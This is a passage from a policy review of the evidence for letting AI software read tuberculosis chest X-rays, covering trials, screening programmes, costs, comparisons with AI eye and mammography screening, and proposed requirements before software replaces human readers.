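The second trial, CASTLE, involved much sicker patients. Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults*, studied 415 people with HIV admitted to a hospital in Zomba. They randomised admission days, so everyone admitted in the same 24 hours got the same care. On some days patients got only the usual tests, and on the others staff added two urine tests for lipoarabinomannan and an X-ray scored by CAD4TB, followed by an Xpert test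 for people whose X-ray scored 60 or more and who could cough up sputum.

Doctors started tuberculosis treatment in 46 of 207 patients (22.2%) on the days with extra tests and in 24 of 208 (11.5%) on the other days. By day 56, 54 patients in the first group and 52 in the second had died. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on deaths in either direction.

CASTLE also provides little evidence about the software. Staff ran the older of the two urine tests on 97% of patients on days with extra tests and 38.5% on other days, and Burke and colleagues attribute most of the extra treatment to this difference. CAD4TB scored 102 of 200 patients at 60 or above, and 67 of the 102 had an Xpert test, but only seven Xpert tests on sputum were positive. Some of the extra patients treated may not have had tuberculosis. Sputum cultures grew the bacterium in only four people in each group,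 though barely half the patients gave a sample.

A trial that compared software with human readers would have to be far larger. If one kind of reading got 90% of people with tuberculosis onto treatment and the other got 80%, a trial in a clinic where 15% of patients have the disease would need about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a community where 0.5% have it, the trial would need about 266,000 in each group. A screening trial of that size is unrealistic, which is a fair reason why none has been done. A triage trial is realistic, because the Dhaka comparison alone covered almost 24,000 patients and the same centres could have randomised them.

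### The trial in Lesotho and South Africa

Researchers can use fewer participants if they test everyone with both of the methods they are comparing. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026) did this in TB TRIAGE+, a trial of 20,023 adults in villages and neighbourhoods in Lesotho and South Africa, reported in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*.

Both methods began with an X-ray scored by CAD4TB. In the first, everyone who scored above a threshold had an Xpert Ultra sputum test. The second used a lower threshold. People with the highest scores went straight to Xpert Ultra, while those with middling scores first had a finger-prick blood test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and went on to Xpert Ultra only if their level was raised. The researchers hoped the cheap blood test would reduce the number of expensive sputum tests without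 missing cases.

Adding the blood test to the software found fewer cases and raised the cost of each one. Of 73 people who tested positive through at least one method and had complete data, the software alone found 69 and the software with the blood test found 60. The difference was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 23.0), and the team had set a non-inferiority margin of 10 points. Each case found cost $5,454 with the software alone and $7,486 with the blood test added. In *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening*, Harkare, Verjans and colleagues (2026) divided the costs by 72 and 60 cases respectively, because they also counted three people in Lesotho who had no blood test result.

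The team took no sputum from people whom both methods had cleared, so the figure of 69 out of 73 is a poor guide to the software's sensitivity because of verification bias.

The trial compared two ways of using the same software, with no human reader, so it cannot show whether software should replace one. Reither and colleagues suggest that a fuller economic study should include radiologists. Each person went through both methods, so the trial also could not compare treatment or deaths between them. Among the people diagnosed in the trial, 70 of 78 (90%) were on treatment at day 56.

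Of the 32,083 adults living in the households, 11,618 (36%) were out when the team came. More than half of those absent were men, who typically have more tuberculosis than women. Better reading of X-rays would not help the people who were out. The software also flagged 9.3% of people in South Africa and 30.2% in Lesotho, although the team had already reset the thresholds separately for each site using data from earlier surveys. The two sites used different X-ray machines.

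None of the three trials measured transmission. Harkare and colleagues cite earlier research showing that community screening can reduce the share of people with tuberculosis. A campaign that uses software might do the same, but that would be evidence for screening and would not show whether software or people should read the X-rays.

### Large programmes with no comparison group

The largest screening numbers come from Delhi. According to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026), health officials and researchers ran 3,566 screening camps in 349 slum clusters between July 2025 and March 2026. They X-rayed 168,568 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. Software from Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them (10.9%). Of those, 16,866 completed a molecular test and 877 had tuberculosis, or one case for every 192 people X-rayed and every 19 tested.

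A high share of the people flagged, 92%, went on to a test, which the researchers credit to collecting sputum at the camps. This is an achievement, because programmes lose patients at this step. But the newspaper's account gives no comparison area and no treatment results. The camps apparently did not test the 150,191 people whom the software cleared. If one in 1,000 of them had tuberculosis, the camps missed about 150 cases. Some of the 877 would have gone to a clinic before long, so the number of extra cases found is below 877 by an unknown amount.

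In Tamil Nadu, *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding* (Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues, 2025) compared mobile screening that used software with conventional methods in five districts. The districts may have differed in how common tuberculosis was or in whom the teams reached, and several of the researchers worked for DeepTek, which sells the software.

*Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* covers 24,945 X-rays from April to December 2022 in Vietnamese district clinics where doctors and qXR both read every X-ray. The doctors saw the software's result but did not have to follow it.

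| | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays flagged by doctors that the software also flagged | 47.3% | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| Xpert tests that were positive | 11.0% | 21.1% | 22.0% |
| People flagged by the software who got no Xpert test | 72.5% | not given | 56.6% |

Confirmed cases rose from 858 to 2,112 per 100,000 X-rays between the first and last quarters. The researchers credit training and the software's support for the doctors. That is plausible, because between the first two quarters the share of tests that were positive doubled while the share of people tested hardly changed, so the doctors were probably getting better at choosing whom to test. But the project had no control clinics, it grew from five facilities to eight, and the patients may have changed. The doctors may also have learned either to read X-rays better or to defer to the software,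 and the agreement figures don't show which.

Over the nine months, the software flagged 2,105 X-rays that the doctors did not, and none of the people with those X-rays had an Xpert test. Some of the flags were surely false alarms that the doctors rightly dismissed, but others were probably cases of tuberculosis. Testing even a few hundred of these people would have shown whether the software or the doctors were right more often, which a country needs to know before it lets software overrule its doctors.

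In the Tondo district of Manila, where MSF twice raised the software's threshold, the software changed the work of the staff on the truck. For *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 staff members and health officials. Unlike the study of the thresholds, theirs also included residents. They interviewed 16 people straight after screening and held group discussions with 19 community leaders. MSF staff said the software let them screen more people and made their workload easier to manage, though the change in roles was difficult at first. They wanted everyone to understand that the software was only for screening. Residents found the process convenient but disagreed about whether a "high-tech" tool was reliable.

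Approval from people who have just been screened on the truck has some value, since a programme cannot work if nobody turns up. But it is weak evidence about missed cases. Half of the 16 had scored below the threshold, and if the software had missed tuberculosis in any of them, they could not have known yet.

### Where a person still looks at the X-ray

In most of these projects someone other than the software saw at least some of the images.

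| Project | X-rays that a person also looked at | What led to a sputum test |
|---|---|---|
| PROSPECT, Malawi | All in the software group, remotely | The score |
| CASTLE, Malawi | Any that ward doctors chose to open | The score or a doctor's request |
| TB TRIAGE+, Lesotho and South Africa | Some; staff could refer people whose X-ray looked suspicious | The score, with or without the blood test |
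| District clinics, Vietnam | All | The doctor's decision |
| Tondo, Manila | Those scoring above the threshold | The score or symptoms |

The Vietnamese study lists four ways of combining software and readers that WHO describes. The software can read first, with a person giving the final reading of every X-ray it marks abnormal. A person can check a portion of the software's results, for example all the abnormal ones and 10% of the normal ones. The software can replace the reader altogether. Finally, the software and a person can both read every X-ray, with an abnormal reading from either leading to a test. The Vietnamese clinics came closest to this last approach, but they left out its main safeguard, because only the doctors' flags led to tests.

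In Tondo, the radiologists stopped reading X-rays that scored below the threshold. This saves them a great deal of time, and they can still spot false alarms, but they cannot catch a case that the software has cleared. The 10% check of normal results in WHO's second arrangement would catch a few of these cases and let the programme estimate roughly how many it was missing.

An older study suggests that such a check would be useful. *Implementation Research to Inform the Use of Xpert MTB/RIF* reports on clinics that used an early version of the software and also used microscopy to test the sputum of people whose X-rays the software scored as normal. Microscopy found eight cases among 2,304 such people, and a radiographer already on site had read four of those eight X-rays as tuberculosis. Eight cases are very few, current software is much better, and the count leaves out cases that the software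 caught and the radiographer missed.

### Other diseases on the same X-ray

There is now a little evidence on how much a programme misses when nobody looks for other diseases, a drawback the WHO panel had noted. In *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores*, radiologists read 525 X-rays from people who scored 70 or more but had no confirmed tuberculosis, past or present. They reported some other abnormality in 245 (46.7%), but the two readers agreed so little that the true share could be quite different.

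In a programme that relies on the score alone, these people give sputum, get a negative result and go home. Those with a heart problem or a tumour may take the result to mean they are healthy. *Incidental radiological findings during clinical tuberculosis screening in Lesotho and South Africa* describes four patients whose X-rays showed another disease, and warns that such diseases are probably at least as common as active tuberculosis among the people screened. It also notes that CAD4TB is not calibrated to detect them.

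Other products are designed to report more than tuberculosis. For *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, FIND tested three of them on 517 X-rays covering more than 20 other diagnoses. Lunit's product marked 97% as abnormal, qXR 94% and DrAID 87%. The researchers conclude that this eases the ethical concern about missed disease, but it does so only partly, because all three products were much less consistent at identifying particular conditions. In many cases they detected an abnormality without identifying it. A programme then needs somewhere to refer the patient and a clinician to interpret the image, which is the expertise the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

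Hospitals that stop using a radiologist for these X-rays lose such findings, but a village with no X-ray service never had them.

### What the reading costs

The published costs do not show a large saving from replacing human readers. Bashir, Kik and colleagues (2022), in *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies*, estimated the cost per X-ray in Pakistan at volumes of 10,000 to 90,000 X-rays per machine. CAD4TB cost between $0.25 and $2.33, depending mainly on volume, because its maker charged a large one-off fee. Products priced per scan cost between $0.94 and $1.90. A radiologist cost $0.93 in a mobile van and $0.70 in a clinic.

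The radiologist figures depend on the staffing Bashir and colleagues assumed. For a van that X-rays 120 people a day, they counted one full-time junior radiologist and one half-time senior radiologist. A junior radiologist alone would cost about $0.47 per X-ray, and the software would be cheaper only at high volume. Their software option still included 5% of a junior radiologist's time for difficult images.

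In July 2026, the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) announced that it and the health agency Unitaid had agreed lower prices with Delft Imaging and DeepTek. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries can now get the software for $2,500 to $2,850 a year per X-ray machine, down from $7,000 to $12,000, with no limit on the number of scans. The fee includes installation, training, maintenance and software updates. For a clinic that takes 11,520 X-rays a year, as Bashir and colleagues assumed, this is 22 to 25 cents per X-ray. They estimated that a radiologist costs $0.70 per X-ray, so the software becomes cheaper at about 4,000 X-rays a year. The agreements set separate prices for detecting other conditions, including lung cancer, silicosis and an enlarged heart.

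Reading the X-rays is a small part of the cost of screening. In TB TRIAGE+, it cost $0.80 per person out of a total of about $20. The largest expense was staff in South Africa and vehicle hire in Lesotho. Even free software would have lowered the cost per case found by only about 4%. Prevalence mattered far more. Harkare and colleagues estimate that the cost per case would have fallen from $5,454 to $2,887 if 1% of people had had tuberculosis.

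The larger savings come from sending fewer people for a sputum test, but people can die if their tuberculosis is missed as a result. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana* models the effect of replacing human reading with CAD4TB for 701 people with symptoms. At a threshold of 56, the cost of diagnosis fell by nearly 30%, from $33,239 to $23,449, and patients gained about ten quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. At a threshold of 68, the health service saved more on tests but missed so many cases that patients lost about nine of these years compared with human reading. These results come from a model, and nobody has yet followed real patients to see whether they would gain or lose.

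## What the tuberculosis case implies for other decisions left to AI

In 2021 WHO allowed software to decide who gets a tuberculosis test, based on evidence it rated as low-certainty. Hospitals, regulators and governments face similar choices about other AI systems. The tuberculosis decision is a good precedent only for choices that share the features that made it reasonable. Most of those features protect the people the software flags much more than the people it clears.

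### Why weak evidence was enough

Many of the clinics WHO had in mind had no trained person available to read an X-ray. Someone the software wrongly clears there is usually no worse off than someone who never had an X-ray. The exception is a person who takes the result as proof of good health and puts off seeing a doctor when a cough starts. Researchers seem not to have measured how often that happens. Where a programme replaced a trained reader with the software, anyone the software misses but the reader would have caught is worse off.

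The task was also narrow. The software returns one score for one disease, so evaluators can test a product on thousands of stored X-rays within days. People the software clears benefit from this narrowness only indirectly, through better products, and they lose the chance that a human reader will notice a tumour on the same X-ray.

Everyone the software flags has a sputum test before taking any drugs, so a programme can tolerate software that refers 40% of healthy people. The sputum test does not help people the software wrongly clears, because they are not given it.

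Laboratory tests can establish fairly well who has tuberculosis, so researchers can count the software's mistakes without relying on another reader's opinion. Testing some of the people the software clears could protect that group very well, but most programmes don't do it.

A programme can also lower the threshold for laboratory testing to miss fewer cases, or raise it and miss more. A programme that never tests the people it clears knows its laboratory costs but not how many cases it misses, so it will probably tend to raise the threshold.

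### An eye test with targets fixed in advance

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors do not treat it in time. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI that checks photographs of the retina for the disease and gives a result without a doctor reading them. It was the first such diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

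*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which the manufacturer, IDx, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. IDx froze the software and fixed its targets before the trial, after discussing the targets with the FDA. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours' training. At the same visit, professional photographers took wider and better images of the participants, regardless of the software's result, and three expert readers at a specialist centre graded those images.

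The software caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The researchers had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. After they corrected for this, sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. In a worst-case analysis, the researchers assumed the software was wrong about all 40 people the centre had not graded, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

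The IDx-DR trial had far fewer cases than WHO's panel, but it gives better evidence about the people the software cleared. Experts graded the images of those people as well as the ones it flagged, so they could count the 25 cases it missed. The trial also measured the software's sensitivity, whereas the panel's evaluators had set each product's threshold to reach a sensitivity of about 90%. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, ten points higher than in the trial's clinics.

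The trial did not compare the AI with human readers. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, and they note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Here too, the alternative to AI was often no reader, but the FDA still required a prospective trial.

In its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, the FDA called missed cases the principal risk. It accepted that risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and repeat screening gives more chances to find it. A negative result from the software therefore comes with an instruction to rescreen the person in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

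A weakness in this reasoning is that the software is valuable because so many people skip their eye examinations, and the same people may skip the repeat test. Offering the test at an ordinary clinic visit may help. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous software raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. But tuberculosis screening campaigns often don't give the people they clear a date to come back.

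The FDA also limited IDx-DR to one model of camera and required a protocol for deciding which software changes need a new submission.

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

Researchers in Sweden tested AI in breast screening by following the women whom screening had cleared. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women randomly assigned either to that system or to one in which AI sorted the mammograms by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

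The main outcome was interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final round. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other group, a rate ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI system narrowly passed, because the data still allow for an 18% increase.

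With 20 percent more interval cancers, screening would have missed about 19 more of the 355 women with cancer in the control group, and its sensitivity would have been about five percentage points lower. WHO's draft requirements for tuberculosis software allow a loss of ten points.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, but part of this gain may be less useful than it looks. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random groups of nearly equal size should have about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Finding some of these early may save lives, and finding others leads to needless treatment, but all of them raise sensitivity, a problem that counting interval cancers avoids.

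*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. An earlier analysis had found 44% less reading work for radiologists, so the trial is good evidence for dropping the second reader on low-risk images. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

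| | Tuberculosis software, 2021 | Eye test, 2018 | Swedish mammography, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the images that AI rates as low-risk | Nobody, if the programme so chooses | Nobody | One radiologist |
| Standard set in advance | 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which few results met | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | At most 20% more interval cancers |
| How researchers found missed cases | Sputum tests, mostly on people already under suspicion | Expert grading, whatever the AI result | Cancers diagnosed after a clear result |
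| Next check for a missed person | Usually none planned in screening | A repeat test in 12 months | The next screening round |

### Images that nobody reads

Two European companies now sell software that clears images without a human reader. One is Oxipit, which makes the tuberculosis product ChestEye. Its separate product ChestLink writes the final report for chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, which could be 15% to 40% of a department's daily reports. ChestLink ran under supervision for more than a year on over 500,000 X-rays before it received a CE mark, according to *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*.

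The other is Vara, a Berlin company that in September 2026 received the first CE mark for software that closes breast screening cases without a radiologist. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the software clears mammograms it classifies as clearly normal and sends all others to at least one radiologist. Vara says around 97% of images are normal, so the number that nobody reads could be very large. More than half of Germany's organised screening programme uses Vara's software, according to MedTech Dive, although the autonomous mode will spread only as national guidelines allow.

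The Swedish trial did not test letting AI read low-risk images alone, since a radiologist still read every one. Vara's best-known study also tested a different mode, as Constantin points out. The company bases its certification on seven years of monitoring in real use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

The published evidence on clearing normal chest X-rays is extensive, but the results vary too much to rely on a pooled figure. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found 11 studies, only two of them prospective, and calculated a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. They concluded that the software is ready for clinical practice. Yet in one study of about a million Indian X-rays, software cleared 99.8% of them and missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones.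 The best large result, close to 100% for both sensitivity and specificity, came from a study by the reviewers' own group, while specificity in the hospital studies averaged about 70%. The gap may come from differences in how the studies decided which X-rays were abnormal.

No laboratory test can show that a chest is normal, so researchers generally have to compare the software with radiologists' opinions. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that there is no agreed definition of "normal". For example, an old scar may be unremarkable in an elderly patient but worth following up in a young one. In the United Kingdom a human operator must sign off every report, so ChestLink's autonomous mode is illegal there despite its CE mark.

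### How good the evidence has to be

Supporters of wider use argue that where readers are scarce, software only has to match the readers available. When WHO's recommendation came out, Madhukar Pai of McGill University said "we miss too many people with TB" and that software could help find them where there are no trained radiologists (Rao 2021, *New TB Screening Tools Combine X-Rays & AI*). In the same article, Andrew Codlin, who later led the Vietnamese comparisons, said qXR would flag 50 X-rays to find the same ten cases for which a human reader would flag 100. In Codlin's published results, qXR's lead over two experienced readers was much smaller, but Genki raised fewer than half as many false alarms as ordinary clinicians at the same sensitivity.

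The diagnoses missed while waiting strengthen their case. In a district with no reader, staff ask about symptoms, which identified about half of the cases in the African prevalence surveys. If an X-ray and software would find 70 of every 100 people with tuberculosis, each year without them means about 20 more missed diagnoses per 100 people with the disease. The Swedish trial took almost five years, from first enrolment in April 2021 to full results in January 2026. By the end of a tuberculosis trial that long, the software version it tested would no longer be on sale. Nguyen and colleagues likewise favour scaling up the tools that WHO has endorsed while researchers evaluate newer ones, provided that programmes check the threshold locally.

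One argument for stricter evidence is that a programme cannot show a negative result is safe unless it tests people who received one. Chen and colleagues want evaluators to test everyone, or a random sample of those the software clears, before a programme sets a threshold. They also want figures on treatment and patients' health, and separate results for groups the software may serve poorly. In one cohort of people with diabetes, raising CAD4TB's threshold from 50 to 70 saved Xpert tests but missed 20 of 74 tuberculosis cases.

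Chen and colleagues would let a programme start after a sound local study, without waiting for an outcome trial. Nash and colleagues set stricter conditions for British hospitals. They want software to be no worse than the professional standard for human reporters, and British institutions to agree safety thresholds before the law changes.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing AI with different alternatives. Pai had in mind rural and remote areas without radiologists, while Nash and colleagues wrote about hospitals that employ radiologists, though too few of them. Both can be right about their own setting. The standard of matching the available reader is also flawed because it gets easier to meet as a health service trains fewer readers. India dropped X-ray reading from its district officers' course in the 1990s, so policy caused part of its shortage of readers.

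They also differ over who should bear the risk. If a programme uses software too early, it saves on tests, but the people it wrongly clears are harmed, along with anyone they infect. If it waits, the harm falls on the people whom symptom questions miss. Nobody can identify the people in either group. A district without readers has the better case for starting, because the second group is probably larger there. A hospital that already has radiologists would be putting people in the first group to save money or time. Patients may not accept that. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

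The dispute over monitoring is easier to settle because it depends on what the monitoring can detect. Vara reasonably argues that even the best model can perform differently outside a study. Its system sets an operating point for each screening site and watches for changes in equipment and daily performance. Such monitoring would catch a shift in scores like the one after Lunit's update. It would not reveal that the software has always missed a certain kind of tuberculosis, because people with that kind would look like everyone else the software clears.

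When a radiologist reads every image, disagreements with the AI can expose mistakes. Nash and colleagues point out that this check disappears once the radiologist stops reading, and that doctors report too few problems with medical devices for their reports to replace it. They suggest having radiologists read a random selection of the images that AI classified as normal.

In tuberculosis the equivalent is a sputum test, and a large programme could afford to test a sample of the people it clears. The Delhi camps confirmed 877 cases and cleared 150,191 people. If the software caught 90% of cases, it missed about 97, and if it caught 70%, it missed about 376. A random sample of 5,000 cleared people would probably contain about three cases at the 90% rate and 12 or 13 at the 70% rate. Testing them would cost about $65,000 at WHO's assumed price and add 30% to the number of tests the camps carried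 out. Monitoring can replace much of the proof needed beforehand, especially where the software isn't replacing a human reader, but only if it includes such a sample.

### What to require before software replaces a reader

The tuberculosis record supports six requirements.

- Evaluators should compare the software with the reader people would otherwise have, on the same cases and with a margin fixed in advance. In Vietnam, Lunit's product beat one reader and fell short of a more experienced one. Where there is no reader, the comparison should be with what the service does instead.
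- They should check the true condition of a random sample of the people the software clears. In Uganda, the estimate of qXR's sensitivity depended heavily on what researchers assumed about the people they had not tested.
- Results should come from the kind of people the service will see, at the threshold it will use, with separate figures for groups at higher risk of being missed. A CAD4TB threshold that worked in Dhaka would have missed over a third of the South African cases, and qXR missed half of the patients diagnosed at the advanced HIV clinic in Maputo.
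- Approval should cover one version of the software, and evaluators should run each update on stored cases before it goes live. A clinic that kept its old threshold through CAD4TB's update would have missed more cases without knowing it.
- The service should plan a next check for the people it clears, such as a date for rescreening. Most people with confirmed tuberculosis in the rural South African survey had no symptoms to bring them back.
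- Researchers should follow people through to treatment, at least once for each main use. In the Vietnamese district clinics, most of the people whom the software flagged never had an Xpert test.

A service with no reader could reasonably start with a modest local study covering the first four points and collect the treatment results as it goes. A service with competent readers has less to gain and more to lose, so it should keep them reading alongside the software until the sample of cleared people shows that they are no longer needed.

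### Decisions the case does not support

The tuberculosis precedent does not cover decisions in which the software's result leads straight to action, such as stopping someone's welfare payments or closing their account with no human or independent check before the harm occurs. If the score alone triggered treatment in the earlier example of screening 10,000 people, nearly 4,000 healthy people would take tuberculosis drugs.

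The tuberculosis evidence gives little support for leaving decisions to AI where nobody can find out whether a rejection was wrong. A tuberculosis programme can test the people it clears, even if it rarely does. A bank can learn whether applicants rejected by the software would have repaid their loans only by lending to some of them. Parole decisions have the same problem, because nobody can observe whether it would have been safe to release a prisoner who was kept inside.

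Some decisions have no independent truth to check against, such as whether an essay is good, whether a candidate suits a job and, to a large extent, whether a chest X-ray is normal. Evaluators can measure how often the software agrees with people, but they cannot tell which is right when the two disagree. Agreement can overstate accuracy, as in the migrant evaluation, where CAD4TB predicted the radiologists' readings much better than it found tuberculosis.

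Success with one group does not justify using AI on another. WHO has not extended its recommendation to children, in whom tuberculosis often appears as swollen lymph nodes or faint changes instead of the cavities common in adults.

The tuberculosis case is weakest as a precedent for general-purpose systems. Tuberculosis software gives one number about one disease. An AI assistant that answers any medical question, or an agent that carries out a long task, has no single threshold to adjust and no fixed list of cases that evaluators could use to count its misses.
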